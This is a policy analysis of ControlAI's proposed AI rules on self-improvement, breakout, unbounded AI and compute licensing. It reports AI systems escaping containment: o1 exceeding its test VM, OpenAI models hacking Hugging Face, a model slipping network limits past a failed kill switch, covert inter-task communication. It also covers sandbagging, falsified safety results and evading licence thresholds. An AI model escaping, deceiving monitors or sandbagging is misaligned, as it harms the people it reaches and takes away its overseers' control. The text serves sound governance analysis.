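Training code is the software that runs training and spreads it across thousands of chips. Engineers can now tell an AI agent what they want and check the code it writes. IFP describes a long-running experiment at Anthropic in which the company's models now clearly beat people, given the same amount of time, at making model training run faster. Miotti's version forbids using AI for this work as long as the regulator looks at the whole chain from one model to the next. The longer rule also forbids it, because writing the code that trains a model is part of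 developing the model.

Using a model to write training data for its successor is a clearer breach. A developer that runs short of good human text can have its current model write more, such as worked solutions to maths problems, then discard the bad ones and train the next model on the rest. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues describe how this could become a loop, which they call speculative, in which a model writes data, trains on it, gets better at writing data, and repeats.

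Some data work is harder to classify. A small trained program that filters spam out of web pages is a found system too, and it improves the next model even though it generates no text. The open web also contains a lot of chatbot text, so a developer that trains on it uses other companies' models, usually without knowing which pages those models generated. A ban that covered accidental use would stop everyone from training on the current web, while a ban that covered only deliberate use would give developers an incentive not to check too closely where their text came from.

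The third stage is grading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. In a simple version, an attempt y with score r changes the weights by η(r − b)∇log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of producing that attempt, b is the average score and η is again the step size. The update raises the probability of an attempt that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below.

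Under Miotti's version, whether training is legal depends on where r comes from. A handwritten program may compare a number with an answer key, or run the model's code to see whether it works. People may also do the grading, but a second language model may not. Developers use model graders mostly where no simple program can check the answer, for example to judge whether advice was honest or a refusal reasonable. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which AI models evaluate other AI systems, and Clymer and colleagues cite it as a way of making models safer. The ban is therefore backwards as a safety rule, because it would leave automated training in mathematics and programming almost untouched while taking away a cheap way to train good behaviour.

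The brief's shorter phrase has a different problem here because it seems to cover training with an automatic checker, in which a model can practise for weeks and improve through its own attempts without a person grading them. That sounds a lot like autonomous self-improvement, but Miotti's version allows it because people write the checker by hand.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, it adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all possible next words x, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the teacher gives "rain" 70% and "snow" 25%, the student learns that "snow" was also plausible, which it could not learn from a single sentence ending in "rain". If the developer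 has only the teacher's text, it trains the student on that.

Companies use distillation to train small, cheap models (students) to imitate large ones (teachers). Miotti's version and the longer rule both forbid it, though most distillation does little to bring superintelligence closer, because the student usually ends up weaker than the teacher. But a developer could let the teacher think about each problem for an hour, train the student to give the same answer immediately, and then let the student think for an hour about harder problems. If repeating this kept working, it would create the kind of loop Miotti fears. A better rule might permit distillation only if the student stays weaker than its teacher, and the regulator would then have to test both.

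IFP wants American agencies to help industry counter "adversarial" distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of a company's model against that company's wishes. ControlAI's rule would ban distillation even when the company allows it. The ban on adversarial distillation may be the only part of the self-improvement ban that American AI companies would welcome.

AI's help in designing experiments may be no more than a paragraph of advice. Researchers normally try a change on small models before they pay for a large one, and someone has to choose the change and judge whether a small gain will survive at full size. IFP calls this skill research taste and thinks the evidence of AI progress is less clear here than in programming. But it cites eight months of Anthropic data suggesting that the company's models have rapidly become good at open-ended tasks, where they must think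 of several approaches and pick one. A suggestion that halves the cost of training clearly counts as considerable help under Miotti's version. Under the longer rule, a court would have to decide whether the model that made the suggestion had "developed" an AI system.

The word "improve" causes the most trouble in safety research. Every wording of the ban allows an AI system to probe a new model for dangerous behaviour without changing it. But the developer will want to retrain the model to fix what the probe found, perhaps with examples that the probing system wrote. A more honest model is an improved model in ordinary English, and the brief makes no exception for it. A legislature could define "improve" as "make more capable", but safety and capability are hard to separate, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful.

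### What compliance would cost

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI's help. If the company's pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2, which is 40% slower. The slowdown would be about 18% with METR's lower figure of 1.3 and about 53% with its higher figure of 3, assuming AI's share of the speedup stayed the same.

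The calculation understates the ban's full effect because it removes only the AI help that has arrived since the 2024–2025 baseline period. Developers were already using trained graders and distillation then, and they would lose those too under Miotti's version or the longer rule. Small, cheap models would become scarcer, and companies would have to pay people to do much of the grading.

ControlAI would regard slower progress as a benefit, and on its own premises it is right. But a 40% slowdown falls far short of 20 years, since work that would take five years at today's pace would take a little over eight. The stronger case for the ban is that it would stop the speedup from growing, which could matter far more if AI systems began to do the most important parts of model training by themselves. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" alone would have hindered Anthropic very little in October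 2026, and prevented very little, because most of the speedup came from AI that assists people.

The ban might badly hurt safety research. IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. This was one project and two people, and much safety work has no score to improve. Still, a ban that took such help away from safety teams would hurt ControlAI's own goal, because the last phase of its plan needs a science of intelligence that doesn't exist yet.

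There is a serious argument against exempting automated safety research from the ban. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with the wrong goals could falsify the results of safety experiments, put bugs in the code, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour when asked to grade it. They advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. These risks support having humans check automated safety research, but not giving it up. An exemption would be worth having even though some companies would interpret it too broadly.

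Anthropic is open to some limits on AI development. Its June paper, *When AI builds itself*, says an AI system that could design its own successor without people "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also calls for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, The Next Web reported. The company would find a pause that binds everyone easier to accept than a ban on its working methods in one country.

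### Other places to draw the line

An older proposal would leave almost every practice in the table legal. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, called for a red line against an AI improving itself or another AI unless people explicitly approve the work and take part in it. A company that met these conditions could keep using model-written code, data and grades.

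Clymer and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as approval. A manager who presses a button to start a six-week training run has approved every update in it without seeing any of them. A regulator would have to measure how many changes a person read before they took effect, how often the person rejected one, and whether the person could explain afterwards what a change did. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes to read one engineer's daily code in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Companies would be tempted to have a model review the code and a person sign the result. Anthropic now publishes a measurement of how well it oversees its agents' actions, and a red line would require a similar measurement from every company.

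Clymer and colleagues tried to make the idea more concrete. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The participants broadly agreed on two thresholds, and on four safeguards developers should have in place before reaching them. A developer reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

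Anthropic may already have crossed this threshold, but that depends on how staff numbers affect the pace of progress, which nobody has measured well. The 40% loss of pace calculated above can stand in for lost productivity. If progress were proportional to staff, laying off half would slow it by 50%, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold. But computing power also limits progress, so the slowdown is probably smaller. If, for example, the pace rises with the square root of staff numbers, halving the staff would slow progress by about 29%, and Anthropic would be over the threshold.

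A company could get better evidence by taking AI agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks. Asking the staff is easier but much less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, how the questions were framed, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a large speedup could come well before full automation.

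AI agents cross the second threshold if they can improve within about a year to the point where they could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and have security good enough to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from stealing the software. This threshold is closer to what ControlAI fears than any count of code, but the direct way to find out whether a system can improve that fast is to let it try. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, so a legislature could not simply copy them into a ban.

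The third alternative grew out of a letter that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the word vague and proposed a definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. Once a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Distillation for a cheap customer-service model would presumably continue as before, and safety research would gain resources, whereas it might lose them under ControlAI's rule.

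Pacing has a more modest goal than ControlAI's plan. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under its proposal than it does today, and the proposal does not try to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Someone who accepts Miotti's argument about extinction would find pacing far too weak, but someone unsure of the argument might reasonably prefer pacing because it sacrifices little if the danger turns out to be small.

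IFP has not yet put numbers on its thresholds, and leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the abilities it produces. One possible measure is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. That length has been doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year, and a government could set the limit at a faster rate. The government would also need to know how much computing power each company gives to automated research, or it could not tell whether anything had changed.

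Current measurements conflict on whether AI progress is speeding up. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models starting a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI abilities as of August 2026. If the law set the limit at twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic right at the limit, and METR's plausible range extends both above and below it. A company that lost a case over the limit would appeal, and the court would want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

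## The bans on breakout and on unbounded AI

The LessWrong commenter who wanted to drop the self-improvement ban accepted the plan's other conditions, which include bans on AI that can escape and on AI whose limits nobody knows. Both bans are stricter than they sound. Hardly anyone defends AI that escapes, but a strict ban on AI with unknown limits would stop more of today's industry than the self-improvement ban would.

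### What counts as breaking out

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti states the rule as "no AIs that can break out of their environment" and compares such an AI to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the cell useless. Under the rule in ControlAI's brief, AI systems "must not be able to escape their designated environments" or reach external systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope unsafe by design.

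An AI model usually runs inside several enclosures at once. A task may give it a single folder of files. That folder is on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), and the real computer is on a company network connected to the internet. Engineers use the word "sandbox" for an enclosure built to isolate a program. Neither wording specifies which enclosure counts. If the innermost enclosure counts, a coding assistant that opens a file in the wrong folder has broken out, but if only the outermost counts, a model could take over a company's entire research network without breaking the rule.

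The word "designated" presumably leaves the choice of environment to the developer. A company could then designate the whole internet as its agent's environment, and nothing the agent did there would count as a breakout. The brief closes this loophole by letting the regulator refuse a connection even when the developer and the customer both want it. Docker expected people to give AI systems access to their email and calendars, and wondered whether a model with such access could buy itself more computing power. Under the brief, a regulator could let an assistant read a calendar but forbid the company from giving it a bank card.

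The regulator could also forbid all web browsing, since the brief contains no test for "unsafe by design". Some discretion makes sense because new kinds of connection keep appearing, but companies that sell AI agents would reasonably want to know the criteria before they build a product. The brief's wording is also ambiguous. The condition about the regulator's opinion might apply to escapes as well as to authorised access, which would make an escape legal until the regulator objected, though ControlAI is very unlikely to have meant that.

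Both versions forbid an ability, but whether a model can escape depends on its enclosure as well as on the model. A weak model can escape from a poorly secured system, while a very capable one may be unable to leave a machine with no network connection. Under Miotti's rule, developers should build the environment so that escape is impossible. If they find that a model can escape anyway, they must remove or constrain the ability, and if they can do neither, the model "shouldn't be around". A developer may therefore keep a dangerous model if its enclosure is secure enough. This is no longer an option once the developer publishes the weights, because each user then chooses the environment.

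### The burden of proof

Miotti puts the burden of proof on the company. This is practical because the company has the weights, the servers and the records of what the model did. A regulator might be unable to prove that a model could escape until the model had already done so.

Docker suggested that companies might not need a rule against breakouts, since breakouts hurt them too. For example, a hedge fund would face legal trouble if its trading model started breaking the law. Miotti agreed that companies have an interest in preventing escapes, but said they also have a short-term economic incentive to give their systems more access, because a system with access to everything can do more for its owner. Miotti favours legal liability as an extra incentive, but also wants compulsory rules because competition and accidents can defeat good intentions.

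Proving that something cannot happen is difficult. Suppose a company runs n independent trials and sees no escape. If p is the chance of an escape in each trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without an escape, the company can say with 95% confidence only that escapes happen in fewer than one task in 1,000. If it runs a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 1,000 escapes daily. Real trials are weaker evidence because they aren't independent, and a model may do things in real work that no tester thought to test for.

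To test whether a model can escape its enclosure, a company also must have it try. The law would therefore have to allow such attempts, provided that a second enclosure surrounds the one being tested.

### From o1 to the pause of September 2026

While developing the policy, Miotti expected a breakout fairly soon, but he was surprised to see something like one in September 2024, in OpenAI's published test results for its model o1. According to Miotti, the testers had given o1 a broken computer security challenge that it could not solve in the intended way. The model gained more control over its virtual machine than the test called for and solved the challenge in a new environment, but it did not leave the server.

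Miotti says o1 broke out of one level of boundary but not all, and acknowledges that people dispute whether this was a breakout. The case for calling it one is that the model got around a limit to reach its goal, which would be dangerous in a more capable system. The case against is that it did the job the testers had given it and stayed on their server. Both descriptions are accurate, so a regulator would first have to decide which boundary counts. Miotti wants clear rules and outside inspectors to settle such cases, so that companies don't judge themselves.

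The incidents of 2026 are less ambiguous. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for ways to act outside it. In one test, it did this while trying to find ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, which is close to the work that the self-improvement ban targets.

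In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This was a breakout under any of ControlAI's wordings. Policy Gradients' commentary on the incident, *Control Failure*, points out that almost no law covers the stage of development at which it happened. A regulator that only checked models before their public release would have been too late. ControlAI's breakout rule avoids this gap because it applies whether or not a company has released the model.

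The next escape, on 20 September, seems to have done less damage. OpenAI was training a research model on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system's defences further.

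This incident would break both versions of the rule, because OpenAI had designated the stored copy of the web as the model's environment and the model left it. The penalty might be lower because the access was limited, but it would still be a violation. OpenAI also couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming its network instead of the model, since Miotti makes the company responsible for both.

OpenAI stopped the work, looked for the fault and tested the repair, which is close to what Miotti asks for. But OpenAI itself decided when the repair was good enough. It had made that kind of judgement before, when it announced new protocols on 18 August after the Hugging Face attack. The second escape came 33 days later, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. An outside inspector might have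 made the same mistake, but would have had less to gain from an early restart.

OpenAI then rebuilt its containment and had its strongest models attack it. They still found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported these results on 23 October, along with the resumption of frontier training with stronger defences. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, which is quick for a large organisation but still long enough for a program to send a lot of data.

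These measures assume that an escape may happen and try to stop it early, whereas ControlAI's brief requires that systems "must not be able to" escape. Read literally, the brief would make every hole OpenAI found an offence until someone closed it, while a company that never looked for holes would appear to comply. A sensible law would be lenient towards companies that find and repair holes, and harsh towards those that don't look.

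### Stating the limits before building

Miotti explains the ban on unbounded AI with the example of a bridge designer, who can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before anyone builds it. Miotti adds that the builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations also work out in advance how their designs could fail. Miotti's version of the rule would make AI developers state a system's limits before deployment, but only for abilities that a government considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or giving out classified information about nuclear weapons.

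Miotti's easiest example is the cancer-scanning program, a convolutional neural network, which is a type of trained system well suited to images. Its developer trains it only on medical scans and doesn't connect it to anything that can run code, so the developer can be confident that it won't hack other systems without having to understand its weights. If the program can answer only "cancer" or "no cancer", each answer carries at most one bit of information (log₂ 2 = 1), which is too little to contain a computer virus, whatever the weights are. Miotti describes the program's output as text, which is a weaker limit because computer code is also text. The program may still miss tumours, but this rule doesn't cover accuracy.

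AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is much more powerful. Miotti thinks its developer could give a "very confident estimate", though perhaps not a certain one, that it will produce only protein structures, especially if it has no access to other tools. This addresses worries about hacking well, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because some toxins are proteins and predicting their shapes falls within AlphaFold's skill. The developer would also need to argue, for example, that knowing a toxin's shape removes none of the main obstacles to making a weapon.

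Docker suggested that "unbounded" meant the same as "general". Miotti disagreed, because he thinks developers could bound general systems too. A general system can handle many kinds of task, and an autonomous one acts without a person directing each step. Whether a system is unbounded depends on what its developer can show about it. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, gives examples that show the difference. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but its developer can bound it by capping its bids. A small language model is general, but testers may be able to show that it is too weak to help with a weapon.

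A system can also be unbounded without being general or autonomous. For example, a program that only invents new molecules, and only when a chemist presses a button, is unbounded if its developer can't say whether it will propose a nerve agent. A better method of analysis could later make the same program bounded without changing its weights.

### What a safety case would have to show

ControlAI's brief enforces the ban through safety cases, which it defines as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". This is weaker in one way than Miotti's demand that developers say what a system can and cannot do, because a developer could admit that a model can help design a pathogen but argue that it will always refuse. The brief is stricter in another way, because it forbids developing a system without a safety case, not just deploying it.

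Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability would satisfy both versions. Miotti's simplest suggestion is that a developer could guarantee that a general model had never trained on chemical data and had not worked out the chemistry from its other training. A regulator could check the first claim by inspecting the training data, though chemistry also appears in cookery writing, news and detective novels. Checking the second would require tests of the finished model. The safety case would also have to address the possibility that a model that knew no chemistry could look it up with a search tool or learn some from a textbook that a user pasted in. Miotti would also accept evidence from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, or from any other method that companies invent.

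*Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI, explains how a developer might organise such an argument. The developer specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable, divides the system into parts, and argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes. Finally, the developer looks for ways the parts could cause harm together. A flow chart connects each claim to the claims that support it, and the developer can assign a probability to each claim.

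Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts to escape in 1% of tasks, the sandbox fails to stop 10% of attempts, and monitoring misses 10% of attempts. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one task in 10,000. But the attempts that monitoring misses may also be the most ingenious. If the sandbox fails to stop 80% of those, the figure rises to eight in 10,000. The framework's last step is meant to catch this kind of error.

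A safety case also fails if one of its assumptions is false. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that went wrong on 20 September. According to IANS, it was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Bridge builders also make assumptions, but they have long records of how steel behaves. No one has such records for a sandbox that holds a model more capable than any before it.

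### Whether any current model could pass

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases remain an "aspirational north star", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings more complexity.

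According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, the documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, though the reviewers work for OpenAI. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. These are serious precautions, but they give reasons to think that a dangerous model will behave well or stay where it is, whereas Miotti wants reasons to think that the model lacks the ability to do harm.

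OpenAI's Astra could not pass Miotti's version of the rule if hacking is an area of concern. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't show that Astra lacks this ability, but under the brief it could still argue that its safeguards and Astra's training prevent the model from using the ability. A regulator would have to judge that argument for every tool a customer might connect, which makes agents harder to approve than chatbots. A small language model with no tools might pass either version, but it would be far less useful than the models that companies now sell.

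Astra also illustrates how little developers can predict. OpenAI first said only that Astra might reach the critical level, and needed more tests of the model to conclude that it did. A bridge builder who could learn a bridge's strength only by finishing it and driving lorries over it would not get a permit. Tests before release may also miss some dangerous abilities, which CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues may become apparent only once a system is working in complex real-world conditions. According to Longterm Wiki, a reviewer in the contest that reviewed the plan's policies mentioned sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging could make an unbounded model look bounded.

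The brief's requirement of a safety case before development is circular, because developers would have to show what a model can do before training it, and they learn what it can do by training it. A legislature could avoid this by splitting the requirement in two. Before training, the developer would have to show that the enclosure will hold even if the model is unusually capable. Before release, the developer would have to make a second case about the abilities that tests had found. OpenAI's new documents resemble the first case, so for frontier training the ban on unbounded AI would at first depend heavily on the ban on breakout.

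### Bounding general systems in principle

Miotti replies that it is "definitely possible" in principle to bound general systems and that developers just haven't done it. He makes a partial exception for "God-like AI", whose limits may be too hard to predict. For less extreme systems, he sees no reason why better interpretability or new ways of designing and training models could not give developers the guarantees they need.

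*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes research in this direction by ARIA, a British government agency. The programme aims to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees, meaning numerical limits on the risk that a system will do something its specification forbids. Its goal is superhuman performance in managing cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. This approach suits a task like running a telecommunications network, where engineers can write the limits as equations. A rule like "give no help with biological weapons" is much harder to write that way, because the same biological information can help a doctor or someone making a weapon.

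Mateusz makes another argument in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. It starts from the idea that alignment is hard because an AI's effects on the world may be of unknown size and impossible to interrupt. ControlAI's two bans address both difficulties, because limiting an AI's abilities limits the size of its effects, and an AI that hasn't left its machine is easier to interrupt. Mateusz considers bounded AI as an option in case neither slowing AI down nor solving the technical problems in time looks promising, whereas ControlAI wants both the bounds and the slowdown.

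These arguments make it plausible that someone will eventually learn to bound a general system, but a company cannot comply with the law with a method that does not exist yet. Until such a method exists, Miotti's version of the rule amounts to a moratorium on the strongest general models. Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose contest entry found that the plan's policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness", openly asked for a moratorium until the tools for analysing general AI catch up. If ControlAI wants the same result, it would do better to call it a moratorium, so that lawmakers know what they are voting for.

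## Licences and computing thresholds

A moratorium on the strongest general models needs a way to identify them. Nobody can measure general intelligence, so ControlAI uses the amount of computation instead. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or a data centre can do in a second. Under ControlAI's brief, a developer needs a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre needs one if it runs at more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

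### Why count operations

Miotti told Docker that computing power is "a very good proxy" for intelligence and roughly the best one available, but still only a proxy. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI bases its case for such thresholds partly on the scaling laws, and adds that dangerous abilities may appear as models grow.

A computing threshold is practical because a developer can work out how much computation a model will need before training starts, while nobody can do a similar calculation for its ability to design a pathogen. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word-pieces in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion word-pieces needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under ControlAI's threshold. With 20 trillion word-pieces, it needs 1.2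 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has to apply for a licence.

The threshold is about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which in 2023 became the first model to exceed it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025, and the total is certainly higher now. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk, so companies that sell in Europe already have a reason to track how much computing they use in training.

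Both figures appear in the general, British and American versions of ControlAI's brief, and in its comments on America's AI Action Plan, formally titled *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). It is less clear whether the plan itself contains them. Wood's list of the plan's headings on dw2 has the same three licences without any numbers, and Miotti gave none in the interview. It is safest to attribute the figures to the later documents.

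In *Taking control* (2023), ControlAI's director Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended that an international body start by forbidding any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a band of regulated runs below that and no restrictions on small ones. The brief sets a threshold ten times higher and requires a licence above it instead of banning training, so every model that needs a training licence under the brief would have been illegal under the 2023 proposal.

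### The three licences

Developers who want to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP need a training licence. They must submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how they would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. In the general and British versions, the plan has to match the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The American version omits the Seoul commitments and uses existing industrial safety boards as its model.

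None of the versions has an upper limit on training compute. A company with a convincing plan could get a licence for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the threshold, unless the regulator decided that the result would break one of the four prohibitions. So the training licence doesn't by itself impose the limit on general intelligence promised in the plan's heading. It lets a regulator refuse training runs, and achieving the plan's 20 years depends on how often the regulator refuses them.

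The compute licence is for cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Holders must keep track of their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do. These requirements are modest, but they apply widely. An Nvidia H100, for years a standard chip for AI work, does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format that developers have mostly used for training. The threshold is therefore about 100 chips, or 13 ordinary eight-chip servers, which many universities and mid-sized companies own. Miotti answered the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that a government need only watch a small number of very large buildings, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 100 chips.

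The brief also doesn't say which number format the threshold uses, though a legislature could fix this in one sentence. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a room of 70 chips could be above or below the threshold depending on which format the regulator uses.

The application licence is for people who build products on a licensed model. In the general and British versions, approval is automatic if the product doesn't significantly upgrade what the model can do. American applicants would have to declare what the product is for and which sectors will use it. They would get automatic approval only if the application closely resembled an existing licence and involved no significant upgrade. A medical product, for example, would still need the usual medical approval. ControlAI argues that without the stricter rule, a company might develop a dangerous general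 model and seek approval for one narrow use.

The difference matters most to the first company to use a model in a new way. Suppose a start-up is the first to connect a licensed model to a farm's irrigation system. In Britain approval would be automatic, because the model would be no more capable than before. In America the start-up would have to wait for a review, though companies that later copied it would not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warns that rules on the use of AI also burden the companies that develop it, because the cost of compliance deters their customers.

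But the Carnegie Endowment also gives a good reason for an application licence. Much of what a modern system can do comes from its scaffolding, which is the software that connects a model to tools and other models, and from the computing power used to run it. A regulator who examined only the trained model would miss both. The application licence could cover them, but someone would have to define a "significant" upgrade, which the brief does not do.

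The application licence also has a gap. It covers applications that use "a licensed model", and the training licence is for developers who are "aiming to train" one. Models that crossed 10²⁵ FLOP before the law passed would not have needed a training licence, so on a literal reading, applications built on them need no licence either. ControlAI presumably wants them covered, but the law would need explicit wording to do so.

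According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Gideon Daniel Giftson T's contest entry faults the licensing framework for a lack of equity. The summary doesn't explain this, but *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes a related complaint about a framework that Anthropic has proposed. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so a law that requires them of everyone protects it from challengers who don't have them yet. The training licence would have some of that effect. This objection is weak for anyone who accepts ControlAI's premises, since having fewer companies near the frontier is close to what ControlAI wants. The complaint is stronger against the application licence, which covers firms that don't train models.

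### Breakout time

A facility that stays just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and so needs no compute licence, would take about 10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach the training threshold at full speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% use, which is a reasonable figure, it would take about 7.9 years. In general, the time is C/(uF), where C is the number of operations needed, F is the speed of the hardware and u is the fraction of that speed actually used.

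Breakout time is a term from arms control. For nuclear weapons, it is the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it dropped its commitments today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines the AI version as the time a country would need to develop dangerous capabilities, or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. The term does not refer to an AI escaping from its environment. A long breakout time gives other countries a chance to notice and respond.

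| Speed of facility | Roughly how many H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 7.9 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 9.5 months |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2.9 days |

Companies already operate data centres of the largest size in the table, and licensing one doesn't make it slower. If the host government decided to ignore a treaty, the breakout time would be a few days. This is why Miotti wants a cap on the total computing power of each data centre as well as a limit on each training run. A violator would then have to smuggle in more chips, and would still need a number of years to train a larger model. He says governments could do this immediately, because it requires no new technology.

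The brief licenses large facilities but leaves out the cap. Miotti described the cap as "a pretty high limit" and gave no number. The formula shows that a high cap and a strict limit on training cannot both be kept if the breakout time is to be measured in years. For a breakout time of two years at 40% use, a cap that protects a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP has to be about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 chips, which is not high. Most of the world's existing AI data centres would exceed it. A cap of 40,000 chips gives the same two years only if the forbidden model needs 10²⁷ FLOP.

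ControlAI's own objections would also apply to a country that imposed such a cap alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay on ControlAI's website, Leahy and Alfour oppose an American ban on new data centres because it would amount to unilateral disarmament. They want thresholds that take effect only once enough countries have joined. The cap therefore makes much more sense as part of a treaty than as a law for one parliament to pass first.

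### Many small sites

The table treats each facility separately. Docker asked what would happen if someone spread a huge training run over a hundred data centres to hide it. Miotti answered that this is currently inefficient, because training depends on how quickly chips can exchange information, and internet links are far slower than links inside a building. He expects good monitoring, together with sanctions on countries that cheat, to deal with the remaining risk.

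If a model has 100 billion weights and each site has to send a two-byte correction for every weight, each site sends 200 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 160 seconds over a fast internet connection of 10 gigabits per second. A training run has many thousands of steps, so exchanging corrections after every step would be impractically slow. But existing methods let the sites work separately for, say, 500 steps between exchanges, which reduces the average delay to about a third of a second per step. The model may learn somewhat less from each step, but a violator might well accept that.

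A hundred sites that each stay just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s have a combined speed of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They could reach the training threshold in 29 days with no loss of speed, or in two months if the distance between them halved it. None of them would need a compute licence, so nobody would be tracking their chips or asking about their customers. The developer would still be breaking the law, because the training licence depends on the model's total computation wherever the work happens, but nobody would be adding up that total.

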